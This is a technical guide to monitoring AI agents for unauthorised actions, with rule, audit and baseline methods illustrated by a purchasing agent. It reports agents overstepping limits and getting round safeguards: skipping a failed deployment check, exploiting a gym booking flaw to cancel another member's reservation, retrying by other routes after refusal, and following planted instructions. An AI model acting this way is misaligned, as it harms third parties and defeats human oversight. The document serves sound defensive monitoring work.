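State checks are also useful after a user refuses an agent's request, because they can show whether the refused change happened anyway. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several of an agent's requests. The agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

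### Six kinds of decision

The table lists six kinds of decision that commonly create exposure. A dependency is a package of outside code that a program needs to run.

| Decision | Exposure | State to compare | Independent business record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting access | An account can do more than its user's job requires | What each account can actually do | Access request; HR list of staff and roles |
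| Changing a configuration | A protection is weaker or off | Security settings, patch levels, agents' prompts | Approved change request |
| Releasing data | Outsiders can read it | Who can open each file or repository | Data owner's approval; contract with the recipient |
| Merging code or adding a dependency | Flawed or malicious code runs with the company's permissions | All packages and versions; security scan results | A person's code review; list of approved packages |
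| Changing a payee or approving a payment | Money goes to an unconfirmed account | Suppliers' account numbers; payment limits | Record of the confirmation call; purchase order and delivery note |
| Closing or suppressing an alert | The problem remains and nobody is looking at it | The condition behind the alert; suppression rules in force | Repair record from the system's owner |

For access, the comparison has to cover what an account can do, because a role's name may not show this. Anthropic reports that an employee asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check blocked it. A note such as "billing access granted" would not have distinguished that role from a read-only one.

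An AI agent can make a configuration change that removes a safeguard so that it can finish a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents, in which a software deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. If the second attempt had gone through, the deployment log would have recorded a success. A state check would test whether the version now running had ever passed the preliminary check.

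Checking after data is released may be too late, because making a file private again doesn't recall the copies people have taken. The company should check the destination before the release and use the later comparison to catch anything that check missed. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it. A flat ban can also work well. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a rule of "never" for private data would have blocked every action in that category that went beyond the task, and none that the task required.

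Code is hard to judge from the command that installs it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval request contributed to the problem. One request was to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. Comparing the installed packages before and after the script runs would show what it added openly, including dependencies. It would not show a malicious change inside a package that the company already used, so the company also needs a security scan.

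A wrong payee exposes the company to further losses. Even if the bank recovers the £48,000, payment for the castings supplier's next invoice will go to the account ending 7715 until someone restores the old number. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested agents on 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions meant to cause harm such as financial fraud, data theft or phishing. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded in the Codex mode that reviews actions automatically, and 19.03% in the mode with full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in Anthropic's equivalent of the reviewed mode. Anthropic gives no separate figure for fraud, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its review system. The results still show that an agent can follow a planted instruction even when software reviews its actions.

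An agent that closes security alerts reduces the queue immediately, but wrongly closed alerts may go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic measured a similar trade-off in its own two-stage system, in which a fast filter flags risky actions and a slower model dismisses the flags it considers mistaken. The second stage cut the false-positive rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, though the exact figures are uncertain because the set is small. Suppression rules deserve particular attention because they also hide future alerts.

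### The gym's waiting list

In August 2026, an AI agent found and used a flaw in a gym's booking system that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, which relays a report by Australia's ABC News, a man named Andrew was using OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude to book the classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up.

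According to the messages in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list. Andrew was now third on the list. He asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats it as an example of specification gaming, because the agent achieved what the user wanted in a way he had not explicitly approved. The public accounts are based on Andrew's report and the agent's messages. The company behind the booking software told the ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters, so nobody outside the company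 can compare those messages with its logs.

The gym's software company could have found the problem without knowing that an AI was involved. Comparing the waiting list before and after would have shown a name missing, with no cancellation request from that member. A search for bookings beyond the permitted date would have revealed the other flaw. Asking the removed customer to rejoin the list repairs the damage for that person, but anyone with a login could still cancel other people's reservations until the company added the missing check.

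### Actions without a recorded approval

Two measures can show whether control over high-impact actions is slipping. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose both as part of a list of things to log for 14 kinds of threat. They call the first the human-in-the-loop bypass rate:

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{high-impact actions executed without a recorded approval}}{\text{all high-impact actions executed}}$$

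The company should calculate the bypass rate separately for each of the six kinds of decision, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one kind. Suppose the purchasing agent changes 10 suppliers' bank details and approves 190 invoices in a month, and the company counts all 200 decisions as high-impact. If 6 have no recorded approval, the overall bypass rate is 3%, but if all 6 are changes of bank details, the rate for that kind of decision is 60%.

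The total should come from the supplier database and the payment service. If it came from the agent's log, any action missing from the log would be left out of both the numerator and the denominator. The approval also has to match what the agent did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

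Standing permissions make the bypass rate harder to measure. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. It found that 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules that amounted to nearly the same thing. If a company counts such rules as approvals, its bypass rate will be close to zero even though nobody looked at the individual actions, so it is better to count standing permissions separately.

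Zhang and colleagues wrote a position paper with invented examples, so they have no measurements of what rate is normal or what rate predicts an incident. Under the pump company's own policy, the target for changes of payee is zero.

### Why a high approval rate can mislead

A bypass rate of zero shows that someone approved every high-impact action, but the approvers may not have read what they approved. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, having earlier reported 93%. A rate that high could mean that users approve requests without reading them, or that they review carefully and nearly all the requests are harmless.

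Other results suggest that many people aren't reading the requests they approve. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. In an experiment arranged by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

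Anthropic ran the study to support a product that replaces these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they may have cared less than employees would. That is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because all the testers worked under the same conditions throughout.

Users can approve the actions that an approval step is meant to prevent. In one condition of the experiment on permission policies, participants wrote rules beforehand that could allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. The agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks, and participants had approved 133 of them, so a bypass rate would have counted only the other 15. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

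*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A sudden run of approval requests from one agent may therefore deserve investigation even if each request looks ordinary.

The company can measure approvers' attention by planting requests they ought to refuse, as Anthropic did. For example, it might insert 20 invented changes of bank details over a quarter, each with an obvious fault, and count how many the approvers reject. The harness must discard these requests even if an approver accepts them. If approvers accept 12 of the 20, their approvals of real requests are weak evidence.

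Asking for approval less often would probably help. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft argued to NIST that systems should send people only high-impact or uncertain actions. Fewer requests need not reduce oversight. Anthropic's data on deployed agents suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. The remaining requests should describe the result of the action. A director learns very little from "Update supplier record 412", but she would have a reason to stop if the request said "Future payments to the castings supplier will go to a different account, and nobody has confirmed it by telephone". *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the action can be undone, with a stronger warning if it can't.

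### Time from action to reversal

The other measure Zhang and colleagues propose is rollback latency, the time from an action until someone manually cancels or reverses it. They interpret consistently short intervals as a sign that the automation often misfires or that someone is exploiting it.

A short interval between an agent's action and its reversal suggests a faulty agent only if there are many reversals, because it also means that staff noticed quickly. Ten reversals out of 200 actions, each within an hour, suggest a faulty agent and attentive staff. A single reversal after 40 days suggests a reliable agent or inattentive staff, and checking a sample of the unreversed actions would help to tell which. The company should report the number of reversals alongside the time they took.

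The average also leaves out exposures that are still open. Suppose the purchasing agent made five bad changes. Staff reversed four of them after 1, 2, 2 and 3 hours, and nobody has noticed the fifth, which is now 30 days old. The average time to reversal is two hours, but it will jump to more than six days once someone finds and reverses the fifth change. Reporting the age of the oldest known open exposure helps after someone has found it, but only state checks and audits can reveal it.

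Splitting the interval into detection delay and repair time is useful because the two have different remedies. If someone finds the wrong account number after three weeks and corrects it in ten minutes, the company needs better detection. If someone finds it within an hour but waits four days for permission to correct it, the approval process is at fault.

Restoring a system's earlier state doesn't always undo the harm. The pump company can restore the account ending 3308 in a minute, but the £48,000 may be gone. For each reversal, the record should state whether the company closed the exposure, recovered the loss, or both. In the gym case, neither the agent nor its user could restore the removed customer's place, so they couldn't control when the reversal would be complete.

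### Auditing by sample

State checks and reversals reveal only the problems that somebody has defined or noticed. To estimate how many others exist, the company can thoroughly examine a random sample of decisions, including the state each one left behind.

Suppose a reviewer examines $n$ randomly chosen decisions and finds no exposure. If the true share of decisions that create an exposure is $p$, the chance that all $n$ are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

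$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean reviews | Approximate upper bound (3/n) | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% |

If a review of 300 sampled decisions finds no security exposure, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of decisions create one, but not that none do. If the true rate were exactly 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no exposures in a sample of 300. If the review finds one exposure, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the company should report that figure rather than replace the decision with another draw.

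A rate below 1% can still mean many exposures. The company in the earlier storage example, whose agents take 200,000 actions a day, might have nearly 2,000 exposures a day and still pass.

The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every exposure they see. If they catch only a share $s$, it becomes roughly $3/(ns)$. At $s = 0.5$, 300 clean reviews give a bound of only 2%. If auditors caught just 13.6% of exposures, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught them, the bound would be about 7%. Auditors with time to investigate should do much better, and the company can measure the share they catch by adding known bad decisions to the sample.

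Repeating a test scenario provides less evidence than testing a new one. Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios 10 times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with automated review. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate. But attempts at the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 cases and the bound would be about 4%. Neither bound applies to attacks in general, because the scenarios weren't a random sample of real attacks.

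A company can make the same mistake by reviewing 300 invoices from one supplier. It should sample at random from the target systems' logs across the whole period it wants to describe. It should also draw a new sample after a change of model or prompt, since the old one describes only the agent before the change.

Each of the six kinds of decision needs its own sample. If access grants make up 1% of an agent's decisions, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Three clean reviews provide almost no evidence about access grants, even though the overall result is "below 1%".

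### When to review every decision

Sampling works for frequent decisions with limited consequences, but not when one bad decision could cause serious harm, because the sample will probably miss it. If a large company's agents change suppliers' bank details 5,000 times a year and one change is fraudulent, a random sample of 300 changes has only a 6% chance of including it.

Even an error rate below 1% could mean as many as 49 bad changes out of 5,000. If each redirected a payment of £48,000, the company could lose about £2.4 million despite a good audit result.

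Reviewing all 5,000 is feasible, at about 20 each working day. Where the harm would be hard to undo, the review should happen before the change takes effect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

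Anthropic's scale for grading harm offers one way to choose which decisions need full review. It runs from 0 for a fully reversible change to local work, through 7 for an action such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to the whole company. A separate scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. A company could also rate the two separately and fully review every decision above a chosen severity, however clearly someone had requested it. The decision about telephone confirmation at the pump company would then get full review, despite the finance manager's instruction.

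Full review has to stay rare, or reviewers will start approving changes without checking them. If four people share the 20 daily changes, each checks five and has time to look up the supplier's old telephone number. The larger company in the storage example has about 2,000 high-impact actions a day, which is too many to review fully, so it would reserve full review for the most severe and sample the rest by type.

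## Rules that detect unauthorised actions

A program can flag an action as unauthorised only if somebody has written down what the agent may do, in terms the program can compare with a log entry. The pump company might describe its purchasing agent's job as "deals with suppliers' invoices and keeps supplier records up to date". A new clerk would probably know not to change a bank account just because someone asked by email, but a program can't work that out from the job description, so the company has to spell out the permitted tools, amounts, suppliers and order of events.

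### From job description to written authority

*Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a procurement agent that may pay for approved cloud services, up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. Its ordinary login lets it review invoices and propose payments, but each payment needs a separate, single-use authorisation.

The pump company can translate its own job description in the same way. Suppose it recently started letting the agent read suppliers' price agreements, email suppliers with queries and pass long attachments to a helper agent.

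| Level | Job description | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "Approves routine invoices" | Approval tool, up to £50,000 |
| Permission | "Answers suppliers' queries" | Email tool, only to addresses in the supplier database |
| Permission | "Keeps supplier records up to date" | Supplier-record tool, for contact details and account numbers |
| Task | "Processes the overnight invoices" | A list of invoice numbers, each with its supplier and purchase order |
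| Sequence | "Follows the payments policy" | No payment to a changed account until a second person has approved that account |
| Sequence | "Keeps prices confidential" | No message to an outsider after reading a restricted file |

Two of these entries have loopholes. The agent can edit contact details, so it could add an address to a supplier's record and then send an email there. The program should therefore check addresses against the previous evening's copy of the database. If the task list comes straight from the mailbox, anyone could add to it by emailing a forged invoice. The scheduling program should instead draw up the list before the session starts and include only invoices that match an open purchase order.

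Companies can write these rules in existing policy languages. Toyoda and colleagues list Rego, Cedar and CEL, which agent gateways already use. Rules about sequences also need a record of earlier steps. *VIGIL* (2026) proposes a language that looks like ordinary access control but applies its rules to the whole run, so a rule can allow an action only after a required earlier step. The program can keep a few values for each task and update them as it goes, instead of rereading the trace at every call. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes this method, with values such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read and whether anyone has given approval.

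### Seven rules for the purchasing agent

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their examples asks the user to confirm a money transfer if the recipient isn't a verified family member. The pump company's rules can have the same three parts. These three concern permissions:

```
rule outside_permissions
  on    any tool call
  if    the tool is not on the agent's list
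        or the destination is not on the tool's list
        or the amount is over the tool's limit
  then  refuse and alert

rule wider_subagent
  on    the agent starting a helper agent
  if    the helper has any permission that its parent lacks
  then  refuse and alert

rule logging_change
  on    any request to edit, delete, shorten or stop a log
  then  hold for someone outside the agent's team
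```

The rule for helper agents compares two sets of allowed actions. If $A(P)$ is the set of all tool calls that a policy $P$ allows, the helper passes only if

$$A(P_{\text{helper}}) \subseteq A(P_{\text{parent}})$$

Comparing policies by eye is hard when they contain many conditions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to compare the old and new versions of one agent's policy. The solver is a program that looks for any call that the new version allows and the old one doesn't.

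The next rule compares each action with the task list. It doesn't apply to read actions, because the agent may have good reason to look at other orders.

```
rule off_task
  on    any call that changes a record, pays or sends
  if    the supplier or invoice is not on the task list
  then  alert
```

The last three rules concern sequences:

```
rule payee_then_payment
  on    a request to approve an invoice
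  if    the supplier's account number changed in this session
        and no second person has approved this exact account number
  then  hold the payment and alert

rule restricted_then_send
  on    any email or upload to an outsider
  if    the agent has read restricted data in this session
  then  hold the message and alert

rule retry_after_refusal
  on    any tool call except a request for approval
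  if    a control or a person refused an earlier call in this session
        and both calls concern the same invoice, record or file
  then  alert
```

In session 2217, `payee_then_payment` would have fired when the agent requested approval of the castings invoice at 07:04:31, because call 9 had changed the account and the approver field contained "none". To cover changes made in earlier sessions, the company should replace "in this session" with a period such as 30 days and store the date of each supplier's last change. It should also put the same check in the payment service, or a human clerk could pay the next invoice into the wrong account.

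If a rule requires approval for the exact account number, the agent cannot use an approval given for something else. *AI-GRACE* (2026) ties each payment approval to the payee, account, amount, currency and date, and requires a new approval if any of them changes. When two people must approve a payment, the system in *Provable Compliance* releases it only if both approved the identical transaction.

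Approvals also have to come from a system the agent doesn't control. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules about sequences of actions. In one recorded attack, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted data. The program counted the first call as an approval, so it raised no alarm.

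### A refusal followed by another attempt

Chetan Arora, a director of education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitoring should treat "was denied access, then tried a different way again" as a red flag. He was commenting on an OpenAI agent that found another way into Australia's Medicare website after being denied access. A refusal signals to the agent that something is off limits, so a refused attempt followed by another by a different route is stronger evidence of a problem than either attempt alone.

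A program can't observe the agent's goal, so `retry_after_refusal` uses the invoice, record or file as a substitute. It should ignore technical failures such as timeouts, because retrying after them is normal. It also exempts requests for approval, since the company wants the agent to ask a person after a refusal.

Some controls encourage retries. When Progent blocks a call, its default message to the agent includes the reason and a request to "try other tools or arguments" to finish the task. This helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but it also means many refusals will lead to another attempt. A company using such messages could alert only when the second attempt succeeds, or when the agent uses a different tool or splits the request into smaller parts. Detailed refusals can also help an attacker. Toyoda and colleagues cite an attack called causality laundering, which extracts information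 from the pattern of refusals. It may be safer to keep the full reason in the log and tell the agent only how to request approval.

### Nine events from one session

Suppose that a week after the castings payment, the task list for session 2290 contains one invoice, B-881, for £62,000 from the company's bearings supplier. The company is testing its seven rules in alert-only mode, so they don't stop anything, but the payment service enforces its own £50,000 limit on each approval.

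| | Time | Action | Rule that fires | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:02:10 | Requests approval of £62,000 for B-881; payment service refuses | `outside_permissions` | Amount |
| 2 | 07:02:31 | Approves £31,000 as part-payment of B-881 | `retry_after_refusal` | Invoice number |
| 3 | 07:02:55 | Changes the bearings supplier's account number | None | |
| 4 | 07:03:14 | Approves the other £31,000 | `payee_then_payment`, `retry_after_refusal` | Approver, invoice number |
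| 5 | 07:03:40 | Reads the bearings supplier's price agreement, a restricted file | None | |
| 6 | 07:04:02 | Emails the bearings supplier to query a price | `restricted_then_send` | Sensitivity label of the file |
| 7 | 07:04:30 | Changes the packaging supplier's telephone number | `off_task` | Supplier |
| 8 | 07:04:51 | Starts a helper agent that can approve £100,000 | `wider_subagent` | Payment limit |
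| 9 | 07:05:20 | Shortens log retention from a year to a day | `logging_change`, `outside_permissions` | Retention period, tool name |

Each of the two £31,000 payments is within the limit, so a rule that checks one call at a time would accept both. The refusal a few seconds earlier shows that the agent is getting round the limit. A cap on the total paid against each invoice would also catch this, even if the agent split the invoice from the start.

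Event 3 triggers nothing because the agent is allowed to edit account numbers, but the program records the change and uses it at event 4. The company could instead hold every change of account until a second person approves it, as its payments policy already requires. That is safer, and `payee_then_payment` would then catch any change that was wrongly approved or that bypassed approval.

The alert at event 6 is probably a false alarm, because the bearings supplier already knows its own prices. The company could exempt messages to the supplier named in the agreement, but only if its file records state which supplier each agreement concerns.

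Event 7 may be the most worrying, although it looks trivial. Staff confirm new bank details by telephoning the supplier, so someone planning to redirect the packaging supplier's payments could first change the telephone number and then answer the confirmation call.

The session produces nine alerts in just over three minutes. The monitoring system should send them to a reviewer as one case, in time order, because each event helps the reviewer understand the others.

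### Alerting afterwards or checking first

In alert-only mode, the agent changes the account number and sends £31,000 to the unconfirmed account 19 seconds later, before anyone could read an alert and intervene.

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much warning five general rules they had written could give, using recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can divert agents from office, banking and travel tasks. Each rule requires approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information out. The table covers the 1,931 attacks that succeeded against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

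| When a rule first fired | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% |
| Only at the final harmful call | 17.7% |
| Never | 29.9% |

Even when a rule fired before the harm occurred, the median warning was only one tool call, so software would have to hold the action itself to prevent the harm.

The check adds little delay. AgentSpec's conditions took 1–3 milliseconds to evaluate, while its coding agent averaged 25 seconds per task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested more elaborate rules on customer-service tasks, including one that tracked each order's original payment method across several calls. Mean running time changed by less than 7% and the mean cost of model calls by less than 4%. Waiting for a person takes far longer. If the purchasing agent holds an invoice at 07:04 and the finance manager arrives at 09:00, the payment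 waits almost two hours.

A bigger problem is that blocking flagged runs would interrupt legitimate work. The five general rules flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this general are suitable for triaging runs for human review but shouldn't be used to block actions.

The false alarms arose mainly because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. A company that records approvals should get far fewer from the same rules.

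Asking a person to confirm every risky action doesn't solve this, because people readily approve requests. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that confirmation also fails if the user doesn't know a file is sensitive.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that short checks on a tool's arguments and the state of the database before an update can sometimes raise the share of tasks an agent completes. The checks stop wrong updates, which can leave the data in a state from which the agent can't recover.

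The pump company could refuse actions outside the agent's permissions and hold three other kinds of action for a person to review: payments to a changed account, messages to outsiders after the agent reads restricted data, and changes to logging. Off-task changes and retries need more judgement, so it is better to start with alerts for those. The company should run each new rule in alert-only mode for a few weeks and count the correct alerts before letting the rule block anything. It also has to decide what happens if the rule program fails. In *AI-GRACE*, new payments are blocked if a required payment control or the record of actions is unavailable. The purchasing agent could still read invoices during such a failure.

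### How well published rule systems work

AgentSpec, Progent and ShieldAgent, all published in 2025, get their rules from different sources. People wrote most of AgentSpec's rules. In Progent, a model writes a list of allowed tool calls for each task, and ordinary software enforces it. ShieldAgent, by Chen, Kang and Li, extracts rules from policy documents and checks actions against them using both models and conventional software.

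| System and test | Result on harmful actions | Effect on legitimate work | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, coding agent | Flagged 333 of 422 programs the agent tried to run | 58 of the 333 were harmless | About 3 ms per check |
| AgentSpec, household robot | No hazardous tasks completed | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | About 1 ms per check |
| Progent, AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Task completion held up | Not reported |
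| ShieldAgent, web agent | Identified 90.1% of broken rules | 4.8% false-positive rate | 31–34 seconds per run |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. For the coding test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files. The agent followed many of them, and people inspected the programs that the rules flagged. Precision was about 83%, but the test included no ordinary programming work, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate for normal use. The researchers had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result shows that the language can express useful rules but is weaker evidence of how well they would detect risks the rule writers hadn't seen.

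There is some evidence that rules written by a model work on unseen cases. Given a tenth of the examples, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87% of the remaining risky programs. Some rules were too narrow because they protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. For example, when told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned the robot from pouring anything, which would also block harmless tasks such as watering a houseplant.

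Progent starts by blocking every tool call that its policy doesn't allow. As the agent learns more, a model can propose changes to the policy. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, and asks for approval of changes that add any. In the AgentDojo test, only 6% of changes needed approval. The main results assume a careless user who approves every request. When people reviewed the policies properly, no attacks succeeded.

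Shi and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the attack success rate without Progent depends heavily on the model. With Anthropic's later Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. There is little independent evidence. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published outside test in which attackers adapted to a policy system of this kind. Progent withstood it, but the test used a single attack template.

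Progent might not have stopped the castings payment, because a policy for processing invoices could reasonably allow both the supplier-record tool and the approval tool. Progent's researchers say it can't prevent misuse within the permissions a task needs, and they left out two AgentDojo attacks that tried to steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says Progent's guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, and that people often make mistakes when writing policies by hand.

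ShieldAgent can handle rules that are hard to express as a tool name and an amount, but it is much slower, and its models can misjudge whether a condition holds. Chen and colleagues also used it to advise a web agent as the agent worked. On tasks in GitLab, a platform for managing code, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so almost half still broke a rule.

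How software recognises an action can matter as much as the rule applied to it. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types by looking for words in their names. Their software treated "ack" as a sign of approval, which matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. It also misclassified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Fixing these errors raised the detection rate for successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and cut the false alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%. A company with a few dozen tools can avoid the problem by assigning each tool's type by hand.

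### Where nobody has drawn the boundary

Arora's main objection to current monitoring is that it "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He argues that if a company hasn't specified what an agent may do, its dashboards compare the agent with a vague, unwritten idea of good behaviour.

Even a carefully written boundary will miss purposes nobody anticipated. Suppose the purchasing agent copies one supplier's prices into the delivery instructions for another, and the second supplier can read those instructions on the company's website. The agent is allowed to edit both records, and `restricted_then_send` covers only emails and uploads, so it misses this. The company can add a rule once someone thinks of this method, but an agent or attacker may find it first.

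A rule can also fail because information is missing. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* gives the example of a sensitive file with an innocuous name in a shared folder. Unless somebody has labelled the file, no rule about restricted data will fire. *ActPlane* (2026) notes that many policies depend on the order of events or the movement of data, which a control that checks only tool calls can't track. This is another reason to add a kernel monitor once an agent can run scripts.

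Boundaries also go out of date. Arora warns that agents gradually gain tools without anyone reconsidering whether the combined permissions still suit the original job. The purchasing agent's access to price agreements was a small risk until the agent could also send email, because the two permissions together created a way to leak prices. Whenever the company adds a tool, it should therefore review every rule, including those that don't mention the tool.

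A rule that flags retries after a refusal can also flag legitimate ones. If the payment service refuses an invoice because the purchase order number is missing, a good agent finds the number and tries again. The company could exempt refusals for missing information, but the exemption would also cover an agent that invented a number. Checking the number against the purchasing system would separate the two cases.

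These are good reasons not to rely on rules alone, but rules still work for boundaries that the company knows. If the supplier database and the approval records are complete, `payee_then_payment` will fire on every payment the agent requests to a recently changed and unapproved account, however convincing the email was. The alert shows the rule and the field, so a reviewer can check it quickly, and the same trace always produces the same result. Shi and colleagues found that adding hand-written rules to Progent cut the attack success rate on a second benchmark, ASB, to zero, compared with 3.9% for rules written by a model.

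To write the rules, managers also have to decide questions they had left to the agent, such as whether its daily task includes changing bank details. Those decisions are useful even if the rules are never triggered. To detect behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule about, the company can compare the agent's current activity with its past activity.

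## Comparing behaviour with a baseline

No rule caught the purchasing agent copying one supplier's prices into another's delivery instructions. But if the agent had rarely edited delivery instructions before, a program comparing the agent's current and past activity could have flagged the edit. The program would need a baseline for the agent's role.

Unusual actions can be authorised, as when an agent processes a new supplier's first invoice, so an alert from a baseline is a reason to review the session but doesn't prove a breach. A baseline can also miss unauthorised actions. If an agent has skipped the same check every day since it started, skipping it will look normal.

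### What a baseline contains

Each baseline should describe one role. If the company pooled its purchasing agent with a coding agent, running a script would look normal for both. After six months, the purchasing agent's baseline might look like this:

| Measure | Usual behaviour | Departure worth examining |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | Supplier edits are about 1% of calls | They reach 10% |
| Order of steps | Open email, look up purchase order, approve | Open email, edit supplier, approve |
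| Destinations | 140 suppliers' addresses | An address the agent has never written to |
| Data volume | Reads 2–5 MB per session | Reads 60 MB |
| Refusals | 0–2 per session | 9 |
| Cost | £3–£5 of model use per session | £20 |
| Working hours | 07:00–07:40 | Activity at 02:00 |

The Australian Government's standard for agentic AI requires agencies to monitor each agent continuously and suggests several of these measures, including the sequence of actions, token use and failed tool calls. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also recommends profiling the arguments that agents pass to their tools.

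A program can test for departures from the baseline in two ways. For categories such as destinations, it can alert on any value that has not appeared before. For quantities, it can calculate the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations a value lies from the average. If the agent sends an average of 6 emails per session with a standard deviation of 2, a session with 14 emails has a z-score of 4. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that uses both tests across 16 kinds of baseline for people and software.

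The company can do most of this comparison without the agent's prompts or reasoning. *TraceAegis* (2025) builds its profile from the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway can collect.

### Scoring the order of steps

One simple method is to estimate how likely each step is, given the step before it. Suppose that over 125 working days the agent opened 5,000 invoice emails. Its next step was to look up the purchase order in 4,500 cases (a probability of 0.9) and to edit the supplier's record in 10 cases (a probability of 0.002).

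The score for a sequence of steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i)$$

The less likely a step is, the more it adds to the score, and common steps add almost nothing. The table compares a typical invoice with the castings invoice from session 2217.

| Invoice | Current step | Next step | Probability | −ln p |
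|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Open email | Look up purchase order | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Usual | Look up purchase order | Approve invoice | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Castings | Open email | Edit supplier record | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| Castings | Edit supplier record | Approve invoice | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The usual invoice scores 0.33 and the castings invoice 9.2. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so these scores mean the agent would follow the usual path 72% of the time and the castings path about once in 10,000 times.

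A step the agent has never taken would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits this kind of model to agent traces, avoids the problem by adding one to every count. If ten steps could follow an email, a new one would get a probability of 1 in 5,010 and add 8.5 to the score. But after a step the agent has taken only 20 times, a new one would get 1 in 30 and add just 3.4. Probabilities based on so few cases are unreliable, and *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) left out any step with fewer than 20 visits when it mapped agents' actions in this way.

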